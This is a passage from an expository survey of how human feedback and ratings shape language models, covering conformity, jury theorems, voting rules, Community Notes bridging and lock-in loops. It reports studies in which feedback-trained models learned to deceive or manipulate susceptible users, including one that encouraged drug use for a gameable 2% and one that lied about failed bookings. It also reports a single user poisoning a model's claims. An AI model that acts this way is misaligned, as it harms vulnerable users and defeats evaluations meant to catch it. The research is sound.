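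Strict protection against strategic raters can leave raters less satisfied overall. With k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by misreporting, can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result from voting theory. Under this theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can serve the group badly.

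Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection against lying. Their method fits a separate reward model to each rater and takes the median of each parameter across the models. If five raters' models give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the median and the average are 3. If the last rater exaggerates enough to raise their weight to 500, the average jumps to 102 but the median stays at 3. Under further assumptions about which behaviours the model can choose between, the benefit of lying shrinks as each rater gives more ratings, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

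The median would also stop prolific raters from counting more than others. But the developer would need to know which ratings came from the same person and have many ratings from each person, and most chatbot users give very few. Someone with several accounts would still count several times.

These theorems show what dishonest raters could achieve, not how many raters are dishonest, but experiments suggest that success need not take many people. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel (2025) reports that one user with no special access can make a lasting change to what a feedback-trained model tells everyone, including false factual claims. The model's general abilities did not suffer, so a routine performance check might not reveal the change.

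### Small groups that need no majority

A small group can also determine how the model treats its own members without outvoting other users. If the prompt reveals what kind of person is asking, the preference share that matters is the share among people of that kind, even if they make up only two per cent of users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to users who were tempted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some, whom the researchers call gameable, rewarded encouragement to do the harmful thing. Each conversation came with a short description of the user. Even when only 2% of users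 were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still advising the others properly. The descriptions usually implied that the gameable users were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the effect persisted without these hints.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. They measure average behaviour, and the model behaved badly only with users who resembled the 2%.

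The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in safety training improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better. But in one setting where the chatbot had learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, the filter stopped the lying and the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead.

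Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how common it is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude, examined more than 500,000 conversations that real users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example because Claude confirmed a theory of persecution or wrote a break-up message for the user to send unchanged.

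Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements and showed signs of regret. But ratings were above average when the conversation showed that a user had come to believe something false. Users can mark down a mistake they have noticed, but they reward responses that mislead them without their noticing. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful response.

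The study also tested whether a reward model passes this preference on. The researchers took up to 32 answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 invented prompts and selected the one that scored highest on a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not much change how often the answers were disempowering. The reward model was therefore less favourable to such answers than the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

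Nobody has yet shown that a deployed model learned from ratings to single out susceptible people. *Who's in Charge?* found more of the worrying conversations among users who seemed vulnerable or dependent on Claude, but those users may ask more often for the kind of help that leads to such conversations.

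## When following the majority leads to true beliefs

A model that amplifies its raters' majority view does harm only when that view is wrong. When most people are right, following the majority is an easy way to be right more often than most individuals are.

### Majority votes and the truth

At D = 1, a learner in the Boyd-Richerson model follows a majority vote of three people. If each of the three is right with probability p, the chance that at least two are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which rearranges to the conformist equation, p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1). When 60% of players know that a ping-pong game goes to 11, the learner is right 64.8% of the time. When only 40% know, the learner is right 35.2% of the time, less often than if it had copied one person at random.

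In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out what happens as the vote gets larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, for questions with one right and one wrong answer. It has two conditions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right reveals nothing about whether the others are.

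If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101. When each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right 2% of the time.

The requirement of equal competence matters too. If someone who is right 90% of the time takes a majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 79% of the time. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists. If two paddle grips are equally good, a large majority for one shows only that it is popular.

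### When natural selection favours conformity

In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) used a simulation to study when a tendency to follow the majority helps people survive. The simulated population was divided into groups, each living in one of two environments with its own best behaviour. In every generation, people copied their predecessors, tried to work out the best behaviour from unreliable clues, and sometimes moved to another group. Those with the best behaviour for their environment were more likely to survive. People inherited their degree of conformity, so selection could change it. Selection favoured conformity under a very broad range of conditions, broader than the range in which people came to rely heavily on copying.

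The explanation resembles Condorcet's theorem. Learning and survival make the best local behaviour common, while migrants keep bringing in other behaviours. A proportional copier adopts the migrants' behaviours as often as they occur, but a conformist mostly avoids them.

The psychologist John Tooby objected that conformity should be harmful when the environment changes, because most people still follow the outdated behaviour. For example, when ping-pong's governing body shortened the game in 2001, a newcomer who copied most players' habits would have learned the old rule. Henrich and Boyd found that conformity still evolved in changing environments, but later models have given more support to Tooby's view.

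Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012), in *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments*, compared differences between places with changes over time. In their model of places, each site has its own best behaviour, and anyone with the wrong one loses a fraction s of their chance of survival. Individual learners always find the best behaviour but pay a cost c for their mistakes along the way. A fraction m of people move in each generation. If conformity costs nothing and there are many sites, conformists take over when

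c > m × s

If a fifth of people move and the penalty is one half, conformists win when learning alone reduces fitness by more than 10%, provided the population grows fast enough to survive. Selection then raises the conformity exponent to its maximum.

In the model of change over time, a new behaviour periodically becomes the best one everywhere. Everybody in the previous generation then has the wrong behaviour, so all copiers get it wrong and only individual learners adapt. Conformists survived only in mixtures with other kinds of learner, under a narrow range of conditions. They mattered even less once Nakahashi and colleagues added learners who copied whatever had the highest payoff. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, describe an earlier model by Whitehead and Richerson in which conformity grew stronger during stable periods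 and then prevented better behaviour from spreading after a change. Populations in that model tended towards extinction.

Conformity works better when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose 40% of players give the right length for a game and the rest divide evenly among four wrong answers. A learner observes three players, follows any two who agree, and otherwise picks one of the three at random. This learner is right 46% of the time, according to a formula that Nakahashi and colleagues derive, compared with 35.2% when all the mistaken players give the same wrong answer. Mistaken players agree with each other less often when their errors are scattered, so the right answer can spread even when most players are wrong.

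### A slight bias can outweigh conformity

Conformists also have to perceive the majority correctly. Two of the 2024 paper's authors had earlier modelled people who infer their group's typical behaviour from a limited number of observations and a slight preconception that everyone shares. Each generation's estimate falls a little closer to the preconception than the group's actual behaviour was, and the next generation starts from there. Manning and colleagues explain that a group influenced only by conformity ends up at the preconception, wherever it started. If the preconception had a constant weight of 1%, the distance between it and the group's behaviour would halve in 69 generations.

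The Boyd-Richerson equation can illustrate the same problem. Suppose a group's tradition is B, and learners mistake a B for an A with probability ε but never make the opposite mistake. A share of p for variant A then looks like p + ε(1 − p), and learners apply the conformist rule to this inflated figure. Even if everyone starts with B, the tradition eventually dies out when

ε > D / (8 + D)

At the strongest conformity, D = 1, a tradition can survive a mistake rate of up to one in nine. At D = 0.2, a rate of 2.4% is enough to eliminate it. A bias towards the truth would eliminate a false tradition in the same way, so the effect on accuracy depends on the direction of the bias. Manning and colleagues conclude that arbitrary traditions probably last because groups reward people who keep to them, and not because of conformity alone.

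### One hundred questions

Suppose a chatbot is asked 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. On 80 of them, 70% of people are right. On the other 20, which involve common misconceptions, only 30% are. Raters prefer whichever answer they believe, and the reference model gives each answer half the time.

At β = 0.1, the trained model gives the majority answer more than 99.9% of the time, so it gets about 80 questions right. A proportional model, trained at β = 1, gets 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 = 62 right on average, the same as a typical person. With these levels of knowledge, the conformist model is more accurate whenever fewer than half the questions are misleading.

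But the conformist model makes the same 20 errors with everyone. If 1,000 users asked it about one of the misconceptions, almost all would hear the same wrong answer, and comparing answers would not reveal a problem. With the proportional model, about 300 would hear the right answer, and the disagreement would at least give people a reason to check. A user could also easily remove the proportional model's extra errors by asking each question many times and taking the most common answer, which would score about 80 as well. Repeatedly asking the conformist model would not recover the minority's answer, although asking it directly how opinion divides might.

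### How shared errors limit a crowd

The people in this example are right 62% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, the majority of a large group would almost always be right, by Condorcet's theorem. But their errors are not independent, because a misleading question misleads most people at once. The table compares the two cases.

| Number of voters | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right in the example |
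|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 67% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

The shared errors make little difference to a group of three, but they keep the majority's accuracy from rising above 80%, however many voters are added.

Secret voting does not make people's errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. For example, raters who have never met may have read the same misleading web page.

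Restating the theorem for one question at a time does not solve the problem either. Once the misleading evidence is held fixed, the remaining errors may well be independent, but most voters are then wrong, so the competence condition fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a theorem with weaker conditions. Voters' errors need to be independent only given the circumstances they share. A competence above 50% must also be at least as common as one equally far below it, so that 70%, for example, is at least as common as 30%. Under these conditions, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but they remain fallible. Their accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the evidence points the right way, plus half the share on which it points neither way.

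Errors can also spread directly from one voter to another. In one classic model that the encyclopedia describes, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose everyone, including the leader, would be right 60% of the time alone. If the others copy the leader 10% of the time, each of them is still right 54% of the time when the leader is wrong, so a large enough crowd can outvote the leader. If they copy 20% of the time, that figure falls to 48%, and a very large crowd follows the leader into error. The crowd is then right only 60% of the time, the same as the leader alone. Very large crowds start to follow the leader's mistakes when people copy more than one vote in six. At 20% copying, a crowd of 101 would do better than a very large one, with the right answer about 72% of the time, because a smaller crowd sometimes outvotes a mistaken leader by chance.

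### When people learn from the model they rate

A chatbot can itself become the opinion leader. People learn from its answers and then approve of answers that match what they have learned. Developers use these people's ratings to train the next version.

Suppose that after each version of the conformist model in the 100-question example, a fifth of the people who disagree with it adopt its answer. After five versions, 90% of people are right on the 80 easier questions, but only 10% are right on the 20 misconceptions. The loop has raised the average person's score from 62 to 74, but it has also reduced the minority who could correct the model's errors from 30% to 10%. Raters now agree more strongly on every question, though nobody has gathered new evidence, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of truth would become more confident in the false answers too.

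Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that such a loop will eventually fix false beliefs in a population. In their mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. People keep making noisy measurements of their own. The chatbot combines everybody's beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and people add its answer to their own evidence with a weight of λ₂. They treat that answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again and again. The group almost certainly settles on a false value if

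(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product of the three numbers is 1, which is the threshold. Below it, the group reaches the truth. At the threshold, if each person holds one unit of belief, the chatbot collects 100 × 0.1 = 10 units, and each person gets back a tenth of those, or 1 unit. At weights of 0.12, each person gets back 1.44 units, so the returned belief grows exponentially. New measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so accidental errors in the early measurements become permanent.

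Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger, so the threshold may be harder to cross in a large population than it looks. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than people, both of which make lock-in less likely.

Their simulation used 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano, with starting opinions on four subjects from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy of the model summarised all the opinions and presented the summary as an expert view, and the agents updated their own opinions. On all four subjects, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme. This shows that the agents converged, but not that they were wrong, because most of the subjects were matters of judgement, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulation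 also involved no training on approval, since the expert got the agents' opinions from its prompt.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version replaced an old one, though results on other measures were less consistent. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, variety appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

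The data record what people typed, which may not be what they believed, and the researchers did not check whether any belief was false. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why variety fell. They also could not see whether OpenAI had trained the new versions on these users' approval.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how a classifier picks up bias from people and how its answers then influence other people. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as more sad. A new set of people then did the task with the classifier. On each trial, they gave an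 initial answer before seeing the classifier's. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50% before the classifier was introduced to 61% in the last block of trials.

People did not drift this way when they saw other people's answers instead. The difference came partly from the classifier's stronger bias and partly from its reputation. Participants who thought the classifier's verdicts came from a person drifted only to 55%.

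The classifier exaggerated the bias most when its training answers were least informative. When the answers were correct except for a 3% bias towards "more sad", it reproduced the 3% bias, but when they were random with the same bias, it labelled every face "more sad". A predictor that learns nothing useful from the faces does best by always giving the more common answer. Raters who are guessing could therefore have a large influence on a model if they happen to favour the same answer.

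Accurate systems had the opposite effect. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots were going right. After working with an algorithm that was always correct, they reduced their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. People also thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though the two had influenced them equally.

These experiments involved simple perceptual judgements, and none of the systems learned from approval. Glickman and Sharot also stopped after one round and did not train a second classifier on the shifted judgements. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy come closer to showing how people respond in an approval loop, because participants trusted a flattering chatbot more and wanted to use it again.

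Work from 2026 has mostly been about language. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) proves that if writers all adapt towards the same model, differences in their style shrink exponentially. If each writer also has reasons to keep a personal style, some variety survives, but less as the pressure to conform increases. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence for three loops that narrow language and concepts: models train on text that other models wrote, alignment training reduces the variety of concepts models express, and people pick up models' vocabulary. Neither paper tests whether people come to hold false beliefs.

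No published study appears to have followed people as they learn from a model, trained a new version on their approval, and then checked what people believe against the truth. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies with their own chatbots could run randomised trials of this kind. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users.

Until such trials exist, the jury theorem gives developers the most useful guidance. An answer's popularity is a reliable sign of its truth only when raters are competent and judge independently. They must be competent on the kind of question being asked, since people who are right on most subjects can still share a misconception about one. They must also form their views without relying on one another, on the same faulty source or on an earlier version of the model. Developers can't tell from the ratings alone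 whether either condition holds, because raters could produce the same 90% preference by checking the answer separately or by all learning it from the chatbot.

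## Changing who rates and how ratings are combined

A developer can affect how competent raters are and how independently they judge. The developer chooses who rates, which answers they see, what else to ask them, and how to combine their replies. Some changes to these choices make a model fairer to the people it serves or make its answers more accurate, but few do both.

### Separating the rater from the asker

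Chatbot users mostly rate answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues call author-coupled labelling. They conjecture that this produces more sycophantic reward models, and therefore more sycophantic chatbots, than ratings from people who did not write the prompt. They reason that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs (self-agreement), and that someone who states a mistaken belief in a prompt presumably holds it.

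Suppose 30% of people mistakenly think that a ping-pong game goes to 21 points, and everybody picks the answer that matches their own belief 80% of the time. If the people who hold this belief rate answers to their own questions, they prefer the answer that agrees with the mistake in 80% of comparisons. If randomly chosen people rate the same answers, they prefer it in 38% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). With a reference model that agrees with the mistake 30% of the time and β = 0.1, training on the believers' ratings produces a model that almost always agrees with it, while training on the randomly chosen people's ratings produces one that agrees 0.3% of the time.

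Outside raters help only when most of them don't share the asker's misconception. If 70% of people held it, random raters would prefer the answer that agrees with the asker in 62% of comparisons, and the trained model would agree 98% of the time. Outside raters may also prefer to see a stranger treated kindly, whatever they believe.

No direct test of the conjecture seems to exist. The nearest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who compared three preference collections and suggest that raters judge differently depending on the role a collection gives them. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement more than Community Alignment's raters did. But Community Alignment's conversations have two to four turns, and the rater wrote every prompt after the first, so at least half of its comparisons also involve the rater's own words. Its raters'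 near-zero preference for agreement suggests that judging answers to their own prompts does not by itself make raters reward flattery. The collections also differ in topics, instructions and candidate answers, so this is weak evidence either way.

Community Alignment could support a better test, because the researchers supplied some opening prompts and raters wrote others. Comparing the same person's choices on both kinds would show whether writing the prompt affects those choices. Another test could build on *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), in which people discuss contested policies with assistants that range from objective to strongly sycophantic. Strangers could rate the same conversations, and any difference between their ratings and the participants' would measure the effect directly.

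### Wider pools need more varied answers

Community Alignment addressed a different problem, the narrow range of both raters and answers in earlier collections. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, first compared what people want from chatbots with what chatbots offer. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel recommendations, participants chose among four answers, most of them selected to express contrasting values, such as traditional or secular views and an emphasis on security or self-expression.

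Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. These values matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

A broad pool of raters cannot correct this alone, because raters can choose only among the answers they see. When a model wrote four candidates independently, which is the usual method, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. For example, if every candidate recommends the handshake grip, raters who prefer the pen grip have no answer to choose that reflects their view.

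The researchers instead asked one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then fine-tuned models to favour particular values. Models tuned on ordinary candidate responses expressed the chosen value better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. Models tuned on the varied candidates did so roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that variety makes preferences easier to learn, but it gives little evidence of how human raters would choose, because a language model chose the preferred answers.

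The finished dataset has 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. For each opening prompt, three of the four candidates come from the new method and the fourth is a model's ordinary answer. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. Raters also explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, so a developer can sometimes tell whether an answer won for its content or its style.

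This design brings the share of raters with a given preference closer to the share in the wider population, but training can still amplify a majority. A representative pool is also no better informed than the public it represents. It could improve accuracy if people in different countries rely on different sources and so share fewer misconceptions, but the researchers did not test this.

### What ordinary pooling computes

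Combining ratings is a form of voting, and social choice theory is the study of voting rules. Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use this theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it.

Developers already use a voting rule, even if they didn't choose one. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when raters differ in ways the reward model cannot observe, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives.

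The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose raters compare three answers about the length of a ping-pong game: 11, 21 and 15 points. The 60% who know the rules put 11 first, then 21, which used to be correct, and then 15. The other 40% think 21 is still correct, so they put it first, then 15, then 11. The answer 11 wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. The answer 21 wins 40% of its comparisons with 11 and all of its comparisons with 15, for an average of 70%, so the Borda count ranks it first.

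A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these results therefore scores 21 highest, about 0.3 above 11, although most raters prefer 11 to either alternative. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, training at β = 0.1 produces a model that answers 21 about 95% of the time. If the developer had never shown raters the answer 15, which nobody ranked first, the trained model would have answered 11 about 98% of the time.

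A rule that counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority vote would choose 11 in both cases. Ge, Halpern and colleagues developed a rule of this kind in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They also showed that standard reward learning can violate an even weaker requirement, that if every rater prefers one answer to another, it should rank higher. This can happen when the reward model computes its scores from a limited set of features.

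Better voting rules reflect raters' opinions more faithfully, but they don't make those opinions more accurate. If 60% of raters believed 21 was correct, majority rule would choose 21 just as reliably. Proportional methods such as Soft Preference Learning prevent the majority view from taking over the output, but a proportional model is still wrong 60% of the time when 60% of raters are wrong.

Gârbacea objects to pooling preferences on fairness grounds, citing Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable requirements all at once. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem's conditions do not transfer exactly to reward models, but concludes that every way of pooling preferences involves a choice of values. Gârbacea therefore recommends training models on each person's own preferences.

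This works well for matters of taste, because users who want short answers and users who want long ones can each get what they prefer. For matters of fact, it could mean telling people who believe in 21 that they are right. The boundary between taste and fact is sometimes unclear. Gârbacea treats a liking for confident assertions as a legitimate difference between users, but a model that always satisfied it would have to sound confident about uncertain answers.

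### Giving reliable raters more weight

If some raters know more than others, a developer can improve accuracy by giving the more knowledgeable raters' votes more weight. For example, suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and two independent novices are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote among the three is less accurate than the expert alone. The best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right, which is 2.2 for the expert and 0.41 for each novice. The expert then outweighs both novices together, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time.

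It is hard to tell which raters are experts without an answer key. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doing this, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example. It starts by treating the majority answer to each question as correct and estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error. It then re-estimates the probable answers, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

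The method works because agreement between raters contains information about their accuracy. In the simplest version, each question has two possible answers and a rater is equally accurate whichever is right. If two raters have accuracies a and b and make independent errors, the share of questions on which they agree, g, satisfies

2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The expert agrees with each novice on 58% of questions, and the novices agree with each other on 52%. These three pairwise agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the raters do better than chance, the only solution is 90% for the expert and 60% for each novice.

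Now suppose that both novices learned the rules from the same outdated website. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they always give the same answer. Solving the equations now gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the novices and 58% for the expert. The weighted vote therefore follows the novices and is right only 60% of the time. The method treats all agreement as evidence of competence, so raters who share a source can look like experts.

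It also assumes that every question has a correct answer. On questions of taste, it would treat raters who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable. If its estimate of a rater's accuracy fell below 50%, that rater's weight would become negative, and their votes would count in favour of whatever they rejected. Developers should therefore use it only on factual questions, and only with data in which several identified people judged the same answers. Community Alignment has such data, but HH-RLHF has only one rater for each prompt.

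### Approval from opposing camps

Bridging methods give weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. The best-known example is X's Community Notes. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the Community Notes algorithm simultaneously learns each rater's viewpoint and which notes appeal across viewpoints, using votes alone.

The central formula, which Li, De and colleagues (2025) set out in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n:

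predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Ratings run from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful. The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The system uses i_n, the note's appeal after accounting for its viewpoint, as the note's score. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the original version, in which a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

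Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp, at +1 on the scale, and 20% to another, at −1. All raters are equally generous, and μ is 0.25. The table compares two notes and leaves out the real algorithm's penalties on large values.

| | Helpful to larger camp | Helpful to smaller camp | Helpful to all raters | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.30 |
| Bridging note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.45 |

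The partisan note gets more votes overall. But the formula attributes much of its support to viewpoint (f_n = 0.35), so its score falls below the 0.40 threshold, while the other note passes. The score depends on the average of the two camps' approval rates, which is 55% for the first note and 70% for the second, so the larger camp's size gives it no advantage in this example. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the system now in use adds separate models for particular topics and groups, and a limit on how strongly a note may lean to one side.

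Bridging removes the advantage of a large or very active camp, which makes it fairer to minorities. Whether it also favours accuracy depends on how the camps' mistakes are related. Suppose half of all proposed notes are true, and each camp approves 80% of true notes and 30% of false ones. Among the notes that one camp approves, 73% are true. If the camps make their mistakes independently, 88% of the notes that both approve are true. If they share all their mistakes, as even opposed camps might when they rely on the same faulty source, the figure stays at 73%.

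The same rule also blocks some true notes. If the two camps make mistakes independently, both approve only 64% of true notes, and one that either camp reliably dislikes may never appear. Community Notes can show nothing in such cases, but a chatbot has to give some answer. If its training rewarded only what opposing camps both accept, it could learn to be vague wherever the facts favour one side.

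Bridging seems to have worked well on at least one subject. A study found that 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). But vaccines are a subject with good authoritative sources, and the figure does not show how accurate the notes would have been under a simple majority vote.

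### Training models on bridging scores

Li and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback, which would train language models to write notes that raters from different camps find helpful. A reward model would predict how various kinds of rater would judge a note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected bridging score, which would serve as the reward.

It still trains models on human approval and only changes how ratings are combined, so it still risks rewarding persuasion. They warn that a model could learn to write false notes that sound polished and neutral, and that better models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They also expect notes to converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest rewarding some originality, and having one AI system criticise each note while another defends it, so that raters see its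 weaknesses.

In a field test on X, AI-written notes won approval from raters with different political leanings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI writer searched for evidence, drafted notes and then filtered them, and it was not trained on ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 10 points higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher.

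A smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status, 13% compared with 18%. This comparison is unfair to the AI writer because its notes usually appeared later and received fewer ratings, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. These results measure helpfulness to raters and may be weak evidence of accuracy.

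X now uses an AI note writer whose training includes community ratings. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe a version of the Grok language model that they trained further on data about which notes people had found helpful. The system drafts several notes with this model and with an ordinary version of Grok, picks the most promising, and rejects those that other models predict will fail. After publication, it monitors the ratings and deletes notes that are rated poorly. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of raters' judgements.

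Nearly every step of this process selects for approval, much like best-of-N sampling. One component compares notes on images and video with their sources, but the evaluation measures speed, helpful status and the number of ratings used, not accuracy. The high accuracy found in earlier notes may not carry over to the new ones, because people wrote the earlier notes without an optimisation process that searched for whatever raters approve. Auditing the new notes against independent evidence would settle this, and it is feasible because X publishes its notes and ratings.

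### When the minority knows better

None of these methods reliably finds the right answer when most people in every camp are wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a method that sometimes does. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of others will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most popular.

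The best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is large and famous, so many people say yes. Suppose 65% do, and on average they expect 80% of people to say yes. The 35% who say no know that the mistake is common, and expect 71% to say yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 71%, or about 77%. Only 65% said yes, so "yes" is less popular than predicted. The method chooses "no" because it is more popular than predicted, at 35% against 23%.

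To see why this works, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 65% would still say yes if it were not, because the city is so well known. Nobody is certain whether it is the capital, so each person predicts that between 65% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is 65% if the true answer is no, which is below the average prediction, and 90% if the true answer is yes, which is above it. Either way, the right answer is more popular than predicted, provided people reason consistently from the same background knowledge.

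Real people are less consistent, but the method still made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. A developer could apply it to chatbot ratings by asking raters which answer is correct and how many other raters will agree, then training on the surprisingly popular answer. This would address shared misconceptions, which wider pools and proportional output leave in place.

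Choosing the surprisingly popular answer can also go wrong when most people are right. Suppose 5% of people hold a false fringe belief. The other 95% expect it to have 3% support, and the believers expect 10%. The average prediction is 3.35%, so the false belief is more popular than predicted, and the method chooses it. Small errors in people's predictions matter most when one side is very small. On questions of taste, a surprisingly popular answer is just one whose support people underestimated, which is no reason to think it is right.

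Peer prediction is a related family of methods that pays raters for honest work without an answer key. Simply paying them to agree would encourage everyone to guess the popular answer. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore subtract the agreement that would occur anyway:

payment = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

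Two raters who always choose the first of two answers agree 100% of the time on both shared and different questions, so they earn nothing. Suppose instead that two raters each judge correctly 80% of the time, and the better answer comes first in half the comparisons. They agree on 68% of shared questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 50% of different ones, so they earn the difference, 0.18, on average.

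This removes the reward for giving the popular answer without looking, but not for relying on a shared superficial cue. If both raters always chose the longer answer, and the longer answer came first half the time, their answers would match on every shared question and half the time on different questions. They would earn 0.5, nearly three times as much as the raters who tried to judge correctly. To detect this, a developer would need to include some questions with known answers.

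## Checking answers against something other than approval

A developer who knows the right answer to a question can reward a model for giving it, whatever raters think. Known answers are scarce, so researchers have also looked for less demanding ways to correct a model. The outside information these methods need ranges from none to a record of how events turned out.

### The model's own majority vote

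Test-time reinforcement learning needs no outside information. A model answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every response that matches it.

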